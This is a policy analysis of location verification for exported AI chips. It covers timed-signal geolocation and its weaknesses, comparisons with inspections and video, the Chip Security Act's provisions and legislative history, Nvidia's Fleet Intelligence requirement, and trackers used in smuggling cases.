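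Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because light is about a third slower in optical fibre than in empty space, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took one millisecond, it would add 150 km to the calculated distance. All these delays make the chip look farther away than it is.

This is why the method is hard to cheat. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen can delay its reply, but the chip cannot sign a challenge before receiving it. A delay would only make the chip look more than 2,600 km from Singapore. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a computer appear to be in another country by passing its traffic through a machine there, but it doesn't help the owner because the challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and the reply still has to travel back.

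An owner could delay a chip's replies so much that they would reveal nothing about its location. Light can travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back in about 133 milliseconds, so a chip that takes longer to reply could be anywhere. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that such a vague result would itself look suspicious.

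A slow reply to a server in Singapore does not prove that a chip is in China. Proving that would require a quick reply to a server near the chip, perhaps in Hong Kong. IAPS distinguished finding a chip that could be anywhere from the easier problem of confirming that it is not in a forbidden country. It thought the easier version was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

### Combining several servers

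One server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle. If several servers time the same chip, the chip must be where their circles overlap. The technical outline suggests that each server take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the fastest, since congestion can only delay a reply.

The servers can narrow the area further by timing signals to one another. Their operators know the distances between the servers, so they can work out how far a signal usually travels in a given time on that region's networks. This estimate gives a smaller circle than the speed of light alone would.

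With this kind of calibration, researchers have located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 servers, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Results depend on the local network. In some countries, internet providers send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes a nearby chip look distant.

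An accuracy of 32 km is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore. BIS now requires licences for AI chips going to either place, so someone could move a chip from its licensed site in one to an unlicensed site in the other and still pass the check. Taiwan and South Korea would need many servers close together because each is so near a country the United States wants to keep chips out of.

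Calibration also makes cheating possible, because it relies on the chip's connection being no faster than an ordinary one. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use dark fibre, meaning spare cable leased for private use, to avoid the usual congestion and detours. For example, if calibration in a region implies that a 30-millisecond reply comes from at most 2,000 km away, a chip on a straight private cable could reply in the same time from 3,000 km away.

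The basic formula would still hold, since it allows for 4,500 km. In the Johor example, even a perfect private line could not carry a reply from Shenzhen in 5 milliseconds. An operator that can put a server close to the chips and far from China can rely on the speed of light and ignore how the network usually behaves. Dark fibre is a bigger threat near the Chinese border, where the operator has to tell apart distances of a few hundred kilometres.

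A smuggler might instead take over a landmark server and make it report false times. Sheng and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes a protocol that still works when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest. It combines signed measurements from many servers, so no single server can decide the result. If a corrupted server in Singapore reported 5 milliseconds for a chip in Shenzhen, an honest server in Kuala Lumpur, only about 300 km from Singapore, would still have to wait about 17 milliseconds for the chip's reply. A chip near Singapore could normally reply to Kuala Lumpur much faster, so the mismatch would justify investigating, although a delayed reply could also explain it.

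### Satellite positioning

GPS is far more precise than timing, with an error of about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. A device using GPS also works out its own position and reports it to the server, so the report is reliable only if both the device and the signals it received are genuine. IAPS found that about $200 of equipment is enough to fake GPS signals.

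An antenna on the roof would solve the problem of the walls, but it would show only its own location, so the owner could leave it in Johor and ship the servers to China. Galileo, the European satellite system, authenticates its signals, which makes them harder to fake. The technical outline suggests using them as a supplement at sites near a border, if owners agree to install antennas.

A device can also estimate its position from nearby mobile masts and wifi routers, usually to within 50 to 500 metres in cities. IAPS rejected this as a main method for AI chips because it depends on insecure public infrastructure and would typically require adding an antenna to the chip. Timing is much less precise than either alternative, but the server measures the delay itself and does not have to rely on information from the chip's owner.

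### How timing compares with inspections and video

Two assessments published in August and September 2026 favour timed signals, though neither recommends using them alone. Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, rated ten mechanisms that they thought the government could introduce within about a year. Six check where a chip is, and the others check who bought it or what it is for. In rating them, Avellar and Grunewald considered how well each would work against state-linked organisations, companies buying through shell firms, and brokers whose only business is smuggling.

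CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, assesses whether each method of locating a chip is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and timed signals currently met all four criteria.

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) | CSET's four criteria |
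|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Meets all four |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Falls short on security |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Falls short on security |
| Sending in a chip on request | High | Relatively invasive | Falls short on security |
| Timed signals | High | Not invasive | Meets all four |

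The two teams disagree most about requiring an owner to send in a chip at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly but admit that the owner could put the right serial number on a different chip or send a replica. Officials could catch either trick by powering up the chip and having it sign a challenge. This would make the method much more secure but require trained staff and equipment at embassies.

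Avellar and Grunewald base their ratings on judgement rather than tests, and their rating for timed signals looks generous. They define "high" as difficult for all three kinds of opponent to evade, and "medium" as possible for a sophisticated opponent to evade. A state-linked organisation with private cables or a hacked landmark server would seem able to evade timed signals. IAPS said in 2024 that moderately advanced opponents could manipulate the method. An ordinary broker would still find it hard to defeat.

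Video has a different weakness because software can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code the auditor has just given them. Like the random challenge in a timed check, the code prevents anyone from preparing the answer beforehand. But software that generates video in real time might add the code to a false picture. Timed checks avoid this problem because software cannot reduce the minimum time a signal needs to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore.

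Smugglers have fooled on-site inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works. For stronger evidence, they suggest that inspectors use serial numbers to pick out suspicious chips and then request attestation, the cryptographic proof of identity, from those chips. A chip can provide this proof with the same key it uses to answer a distant server.

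CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. This is partly because inspectors have to travel to each site, while one set of servers can check a growing number of chips at little extra cost.

The result held across many scenarios, which suggests that it does not depend on one lucky set of assumptions. It is weaker evidence of how many chips a real system would catch, since smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the cost of evading checks would probably deter some smuggling but that nobody could know how much.

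CSET still wants inspectors to follow up leads from timed signals. It also argues that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention and limit the checks' net value.

### Cost and control

The 2024 IAPS report estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, but that figure is out of date. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware alone at under $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

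Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the value of the chips. If the servers covered a million chips, it would come to $12.50 per chip each year, while each chip often costs tens of thousands of dollars. The same money would pay for about 25 of the extra enforcement agents in BIS's latest budget request. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the agents needed to investigate failed checks.

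Developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, cites the H100 demonstration in calling the method one of the most promising ways to deal with smuggling. The prototype shows that a chip can take part in the timing check without new hardware, but not how the system would work with a million chips on many different networks, or with owners trying to defeat it.

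Avellar and Grunewald propose that the servers be run by chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD, which already control the firmware. CSET would rather have an independent operator certified by BIS, because a manufacturer would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia, for example, might lose a large customer by reporting it. An independent operator would still need the manufacturers' help to confirm which chip had signed a reply.

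CSET would at first let companies try any technical method that met its criteria. BIS could then require the best one or continue to allow a choice. This would help reveal practical problems before the rules became fixed, but it would also give smugglers time to look for the weakest method.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the timing system would not show what a chip was computing or exactly where it was. This is good for customers' privacy, but it also means the system cannot detect Chinese companies using chips remotely.

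Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale, partly because it would take vast infrastructure. That reason is unconvincing for timed signals, since it is estimated that a few hundred rented servers may be enough. The article's point about international cooperation is stronger. A server in Singapore can time a chip in Malaysia without anyone's permission, but an American official who wants to enter the building may need help from the Malaysian government.

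### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so timing checks will not immediately reveal that a smuggler has diverted it before installation. If BIS knew when the buyer was supposed to install the chip, it could notice that the first reply was overdue, though by then the chip might have been in China for weeks.

A smuggler can also keep installed chips offline and still train models, because the chips in a cluster need to connect to each other but not to the public internet. Investigators may therefore rarely see a smuggled chip reply from China. The usual sign of smuggling would be a chip that never replied or that stopped replying.

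Honest owners' chips will sometimes fail to respond too. Firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so an owner has to change the network's settings to let the challenges through, and a later change might block them again. A chip may have broken or be in storage between owners. Some data centres are kept off the internet for security. The technical outline would require owners to report when they sold or retired a chip, which would explain some of the missing responses but would also give smugglers an excuse.

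Chips already sold are harder to bring into the system because their owners would have to install new firmware, and anyone holding smuggled chips has good reason not to. Most of the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled to China would therefore remain untracked. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia's tracking software supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, so even willing owners of older chips may be unable to take part for now.

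The system also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler could copy the key from a chip in Shenzhen to a computer in Johor, the computer could sign challenges and answer as quickly as if the chip were in Johor. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, though the smuggled chips might be valuable enough for someone to try.

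Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys. The ordinary processor beside the AI chip, which handles its communications, might be an easier target. Under the technical outline, this processor should only pass messages along and must never be able to copy the key. A flaw in that design could let smugglers imitate many chips without opening any of them.

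### What a failed check tells an investigator

A quick, properly signed reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, as long as the key is still secret. A slow reply or no reply is much weaker evidence of smuggling, because a damaged cable could send traffic on a longer route or the data centre might change its internet provider. The technical outline proposes comparing measurements taken over hours or days and raising an alarm only if the suspicious pattern persists.

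Even a low error rate could cause many false alarms, because honest owners hold most exported chips. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of a million chips, or 10,000. If the system raised an alarm for all of these and, by mistake, for 1 per cent of the rest, about half of its nearly 20,000 alarms would be false. Officials should therefore not treat an alarm as proof that a chip was diverted.

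But investigators would not have to visit 20,000 sites. Chips in one building share a network, so a broken connection might stop thousands from replying at once, and investigators could resolve this with a single phone call. Two chips that stopped replying in a large cluster would probably be faulty, but if several thousand chips from one small reseller never replied after delivery, BIS would have good reason to demand records and send an inspector.

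BIS also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be, updated at every resale. CSET proposes making one organisation responsible for knowing the intended location of every chip and reporting any that are elsewhere. It suggests BIS, the chip designers or a trusted outside body.

A register would also make cheating harder, because smugglers could not invent a new location for a chip whenever they liked. If they copied the key from a chip in a declared Johor data centre, they would have to keep answering from Johor for as long as the register listed the chip there, and be ready for an inspector who asked to see it.

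In the early 1990s, international nuclear inspectors learned that they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq because they had concentrated on the facilities it had declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite this as a warning about relying on inspections, but it also applies to timed signals. Owners with nothing to hide will answer, but investigators will need shipping records, tips and intelligence to find many of the others.

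Errors would do more harm if chips switched themselves off after a failed check. A damaged cable that would otherwise lead only to a question from BIS, and take up some of the owner's time, could instead shut down computing at a hospital or bank. The technical outline accepts that slowing or disabling chips would give owners a strong reason to comply, but it would allow this only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security.

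## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking software

The Chip Security Act would enable American companies to tell whether AI chips they sold abroad have reached China, but would not make the chips switch themselves off. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Meanwhile, Nvidia, whose trade association opposed the Act, had told some foreign customers to install its own tracking software.

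### What exporters would have to do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the bill in the House of Representatives with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. A revised version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers chips and computers already under the AI chip controls if their makers design or market them for data centres. It exempts gaming cards, ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. Because of that last exemption, the bill could help protect a lead over China but could not enforce a capability cap.

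Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports to another country, or transfers to a new user inside a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce adds. Commerce could accept any of these:

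- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's data centre;
- periodic statements, from an American company or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server;
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce thinks can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the statements "attestations", but they are a company's word, not cryptographic proof. An American company that relied on them would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft, for instance, might vouch for the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia without sending them any timed signals. That seems reasonable for a company that keeps careful inventories and is subject to American courts. It would also leave BIS more time for small resellers, which cannot offer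 the same assurance.

The test that the bill requires is as narrow as the one in the AI Action Plan, since a chip only has to be outside certain countries to pass. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. This record would be close to the register that CSET wants, but Commerce would not have to create it.

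Chips already abroad would come under the rules only when their owners sold them or moved them to another country, so a data centre that kept its old H100s would not have to do anything new. But most of the chips a smuggler could buy second-hand in 2028 would have no mechanism before the sale, and the smuggler would be unlikely to add one.

The Chip Security Act mostly doesn't cover renting out computing power. Commerce would have to study ways to detect whether somebody has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the duty that follows covers only diversion. A data centre could therefore comply with the Act while selling computing power to a customer in Beijing, although BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access might still forbid the sale.

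A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties that apply to other violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the controls. Manufacturers such as TSMC would be exempt unless they also designed the chips. If a smuggler bypassed a working mechanism and took a chip to China, the smuggler would have violated existing export controls, but the seller would not necessarily have broken the new rules.

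### How much the bill leaves to Commerce

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to tell Congress which mechanisms it recommended, until late September to propose rules, and until the end of the year to make them final. By the end of 2028 it would have to assess whether the mechanisms needed improving, and would repeat the assessment each year for three years. It could take up to two years after an assessment to require improvements, so the first improvements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

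That is slow compared with the plans that depend on tracking. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive in 2027, and Anthropic hopes the loopholes will be closed by 2028. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026) urges people to press it to do so.

Rehman also objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of a visit can bring missing chips back for the day or borrow replacements. Nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for this reason. The word "periodic" would allow Commerce to order surprise visits, but also to accept one scheduled visit a year.

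A change in the Act's wording since March 2026 has given the Commerce Department more discretion. The version that Rehman quotes would have required the department to mandate reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires this only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the department itself sends to Congress. A Commerce Secretary who disliked tracking could recommend little beyond yearly audits and would probably still comply with the law.

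The reporting requirement has also become weaker. The original bill would have required exporters to report diversion and tampering, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Under the June version, Commerce "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is outside the forbidden countries, after giving them reasonable time to check or repair it. The delay makes sense because most of these failures will have an innocent explanation. But if Commerce left out the reporting rule, a company could run a working location check and not tell BIS when a chip failed it.

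Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and by company. It might demand timed signals from a new reseller in Malaysia but accept a signed statement from Google. This flexibility is sensible because the risk varies so much, but it would let a well-connected company lobby for an easier method.

Finally, the department could waive any of the requirements if it decided that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips without such checks. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The case for a waiver would be hard to make now because Huawei is short of memory, but it could become easier around 2030 if Chinese production catches up.

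### From a 180-day deadline to the defence bill

Huizenga, Foster and six other members, three from each party, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on 15 May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, which came out about a week earlier. Between the two bills, the Trump administration announced the end of the Diffusion Framework.

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. Its supporters soon loosened it in a later draft that let companies use audits and certifications, and an amendment of 29 August 2025 extended the deadline to one year (House Rules Committee, 2025). Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry. The longer deadline also has a technical justification, since Commerce would have struggled to choose a method, consult the public and write worldwide rules in six months.

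On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

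Supporters then looked for a faster route than separate floor votes in each chamber. Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. Huizenga offered his June text as an amendment to the House's version. A package of changes to the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to a July article reposted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's bill was stalled, as MeriTalk reported at the time.

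The two related bills would cut China's supply in other ways. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and press allies to adopt the same rules. The Blackwell ban would simplify one part of tracking, because any Blackwell chip tracked to Shanghai during the ban would be there illegally, whereas an H200 might have a licence.

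Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, and his was the last agreement congressional leaders needed, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill but had not yet released the final text.

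The Chip Security Act was therefore not law in early December, and its wording could still change. Congress also sometimes drops provisions from a defence bill late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill.

### Why hawks and safety advocates support it

Most of the bill's supporters want to keep American chips away from the Chinese military. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, urged members to vote for the bill on similar grounds in its *Action Alert* (2026). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Dorsey's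 commentary in favour of timed signals.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, endorsed the bill in the same month as the committee vote. Its parent organisation worries mainly about catastrophes caused by AI, and Hendrycks wanted tracking mainly to stop terrorists and rogue states. The Act is poorly suited to that purpose because it targets chips that cross into embargoed countries. A cult with eight chips in Japan would pass every check. The Action Fund may still have good reason to support the Act, because firmware and registers built for export controls could later be used for other purposes. But nothing in the bill would extend them to chips in American data centres, where much of the most dangerous training is likely to happen.

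Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who often criticises large companies, also backs all three bills. She told the Senate hearing on 3 December that anyone should be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to. The coalition stays united partly because its members can support tracking chips without agreeing on who should have them.

The bill could also lead to more chip exports. Commerce would have to say in its first report whether the government could relax controls on some countries if their chips carried approved mechanisms. Huizenga argued that the bill directly supports the AI Action Plan, which paired location checks with wider exports. This is an attractive bargain if the checks work. But if Commerce chose a weak method and relaxed controls because of it, smugglers would have more chips to steal and only a slightly higher risk of being caught.

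### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

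Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events, but it fits the other evidence. Developers have already built a rudimentary timing prototype for the H100, and less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers to use location software. The company would now find it hard to argue that the basic task is impossible.

The association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because the prototype and Nvidia's existing customers show only that cooperative owners can report where their chips are. The association also represents companies that have less experience than Nvidia with this kind of software and might find a one-year deadline harder to meet.

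The objection is much weaker against the current text, however. A company that could not make timed signals work might be able to use signed statements or audits instead, and auditing stock is a long-established practice. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and it does not direct Commerce to order location checks that need new hardware. These changes answer the industry's complaint about feasibility by letting Commerce accept methods that smugglers can evade more easily.

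### Fears of a back door

If American law makes Nvidia add a location check to its chips, foreign buyers may also suspect a back door, which is a hidden way for a device's maker or a government to get into it without the owner's consent. The owner of a data centre in Brazil, for example, cannot check everything that Nvidia's firmware does. The owner may suspect that the location check also reveals what the chips are computing, or that Washington could use it to turn them off during a trade dispute. Some owners might then buy from another company.

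China's internet regulator raised this fear when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July 2025. It told the company to supply documents and said that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. No committee had yet voted on the Chip Security Act.

Five days later, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement under the heading "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's processors had no such features and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments would eventually find a way to use them. He compared a built-in kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He distinguished this from software for finding a lost phone, which is optional and under the owner's control.

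Supporters of the bill reply that it does not require a kill switch and that a location check only has to show roughly where a chip is. According to the June text, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

The clause means only that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid the department to require one, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce could also use the yearly assessments to examine "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use. A suspicious buyer could reasonably want Congress to ban kill switch requirements outright. The bill's supporters would have little reason to object, since they say they don't want kill switches.

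The bill's text has nevertheless changed in the buyers' favour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law criticised the original Senate bill for requiring Commerce and the Defense Department to study ways to modify how chips work. The June version drops that language and requires Commerce to study how to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them.

The Center also warned that attackers who broke the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or disable them. The exemption for chips in the United States addresses only part of this concern. Allied governments would still have the feature in their data centres, and a company that used the same firmware worldwide might leave the code on American chips, even if it never switched it on. Commerce would have to prioritise reducing such risks when designing later mechanisms.

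How many sales the United States would lose depends on what else buyers could get. Other American designers would have to follow the same law, and Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, let alone for other countries such as Brazil. Few buyers could therefore switch suppliers in the next several years, even if they wanted to. The fear could reduce sales more in the 2030s, when some of them may have a choice.

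The bill might make less difference in China than Nvidia's troubles in 2025 suggest. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 in 2026 even though no American rule required that chip to report its location, so removing tracking would probably not have opened the market. The Chinese government also objects to the controls themselves. In July 2026, when the three bills looked likely to be added to the defence bill, it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

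### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It helped customers monitor the health and performance of their chips across several data centres, and it could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. At that stage customers chose whether to install it, so it was much like the phone-finding software that Reber had accepted.

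Nvidia then required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Providers could still refuse, but they would give up the partner status that helps them win customers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said that "neoclouds" outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, unlike Amazon or Microsoft, which sell many other cloud services. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and that Nvidia said the requirement would help combat smuggling and diversion.

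Fleet Intelligence uses message travel times and data that servers report about themselves to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The timing check resembles the method that IAPS proposed. Its strength depends on where Nvidia puts its own servers and on whether each chip signs a fresh challenge, as the newer chips can. The self-reported data is weaker evidence because a dishonest owner controls the server and could falsify it.

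The software already covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. That is a sizeable trial, but only about 0.5 per cent of the AI chips of all makes shipped by late 2025.

*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain whether customers must install the software on equipment they already own. The article also cautions that Fleet Intelligence is not a built-in GPS device or a remote off switch. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery, to apply BIS's new rules on remote access worldwide, and to create senior posts for compliance and national security.

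The requirement is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement by Reber's own test. He defended phone-finding software because the owner chooses it, but a neocloud in Malaysia will no longer have a choice if it wants Nvidia's chips. The software is still not a kill switch, and it is not a back door in the usual sense because customers know it is there. Nvidia has in effect accepted that some buyers will tolerate a location check, which weakens the warning from its side of the debate that a legal mandate would drive them away.

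### Huang before the Senate

Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but he now told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

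Both of Huang's claims could be true. A seller is liable for a later diversion only if it knew about the plan, so Nvidia could obey every rule while its chips passed through several resellers to China. That is a reason to change the rules. If the supply chain is too complicated for Nvidia to follow, BIS is very unlikely to be able to follow it with shipping records alone. A register that Commerce updated at each resale would address this problem.

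In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Neither Fleet Intelligence's location check nor the Chip Security Act would detect such use.

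Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who promotes the AI Overwatch Act, was sceptical of Nvidia's new cooperation. He said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked how Huang could now claim to support it. His complaint was about a sales ban rather than tracking, but it bears on whether Congress should rely on Nvidia to police its own customers.

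### A company's rules and a legal duty

Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act could use the same software, but they differ in who must comply and what happens when a chip goes missing.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Neoclouds outside the United States that use Nvidia's chips | Any company that exports covered AI chips or resells them abroad |
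| Who sees the data | Nvidia, which can use it to support BIS's checks | Whoever runs the mechanism, plus Commerce if it asks for the data |
| Who faces a penalty | A customer, which could lose Nvidia's business | A company that breaks the rules, under export control law |

The most important difference between the Act and Nvidia's rule is what they cover. A neocloud with a real data centre and a reputation to protect is less likely to smuggle chips than a shell company that buys two hundred servers and disappears. Nvidia's rule would miss the shell company if it did not call itself a cloud provider. The rule also leaves out AMD's chips, so a customer who disliked the software could switch to them. The Act would cover all American chip designers and follow a chip through each declared resale, but buyers who lied about a resale would have to be caught another way.

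Nvidia has one advantage over BIS in that it knows what it shipped. If it delivered 5,000 chips to a customer and only 3,000 appeared in Fleet Intelligence, it could ask about the rest within days. For chips sold through distributors, it would also need the distributors' sales records. Under the Act, Commerce could demand those records from everyone in the chain, while Nvidia can only make them a condition of doing business.

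Nvidia's response to the answer is less certain, given the conflict of interest that led CSET to prefer an independent operator. Nvidia could accept a poor excuse from a large customer, or stop supplying the customer without telling BIS. A legal duty to report would remove much of that temptation, since Nvidia would risk a fine for keeping quiet. So it matters whether Commerce includes the reporting rule, which the June text makes optional.

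Giving data to Nvidia may differ little from giving it to the American government, though customers may prefer Nvidia. Nvidia offers the software partly to help with government checks, and BIS can already demand records from an American company. A law could give customers more protection than they have now if the rules specified who may see the data and for how long. The June text requires Commerce to ask the public how companies should share the data securely, and to consider countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

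Nvidia could in principle have its foreign neoclouds reporting in early 2027, months before Commerce would have to propose a rule, and it can fix faults in the software without a change in regulation. Commerce might then accept Fleet Intelligence as one of the approved mechanisms. If it did, Nvidia would keep running the system but could no longer drop the requirement when a large customer complained or Congress lost interest.

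## Smuggling cases and how much they matter to the American lead

So far, American investigators have pursued chip smugglers with older tools than timed signals, such as trackers hidden in boxes of servers. Prosecutors have charged people ranging from an outside broker to a co-founder of a server company. The effect of better tracking on the American lead depends on how much of China's compute comes from smuggled chips and how many months of progress that compute gives China.

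### Trackers hidden in shipments

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, a Reuters story from August 2025. They track only shipments they already suspect will end up in China. BIS usually takes part, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes do. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

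The method of putting trackers in shipments is decades old. In 1985, customs officers intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval to place a tracker, but a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial.

A tracker can show investigators the route a server took, which a timed signal cannot do while the chip is switched off. But two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly check diverted servers for trackers. In a case against two Chinese nationals accused of illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, an affidavit quotes a message to one defendant about a batch of H200 servers: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

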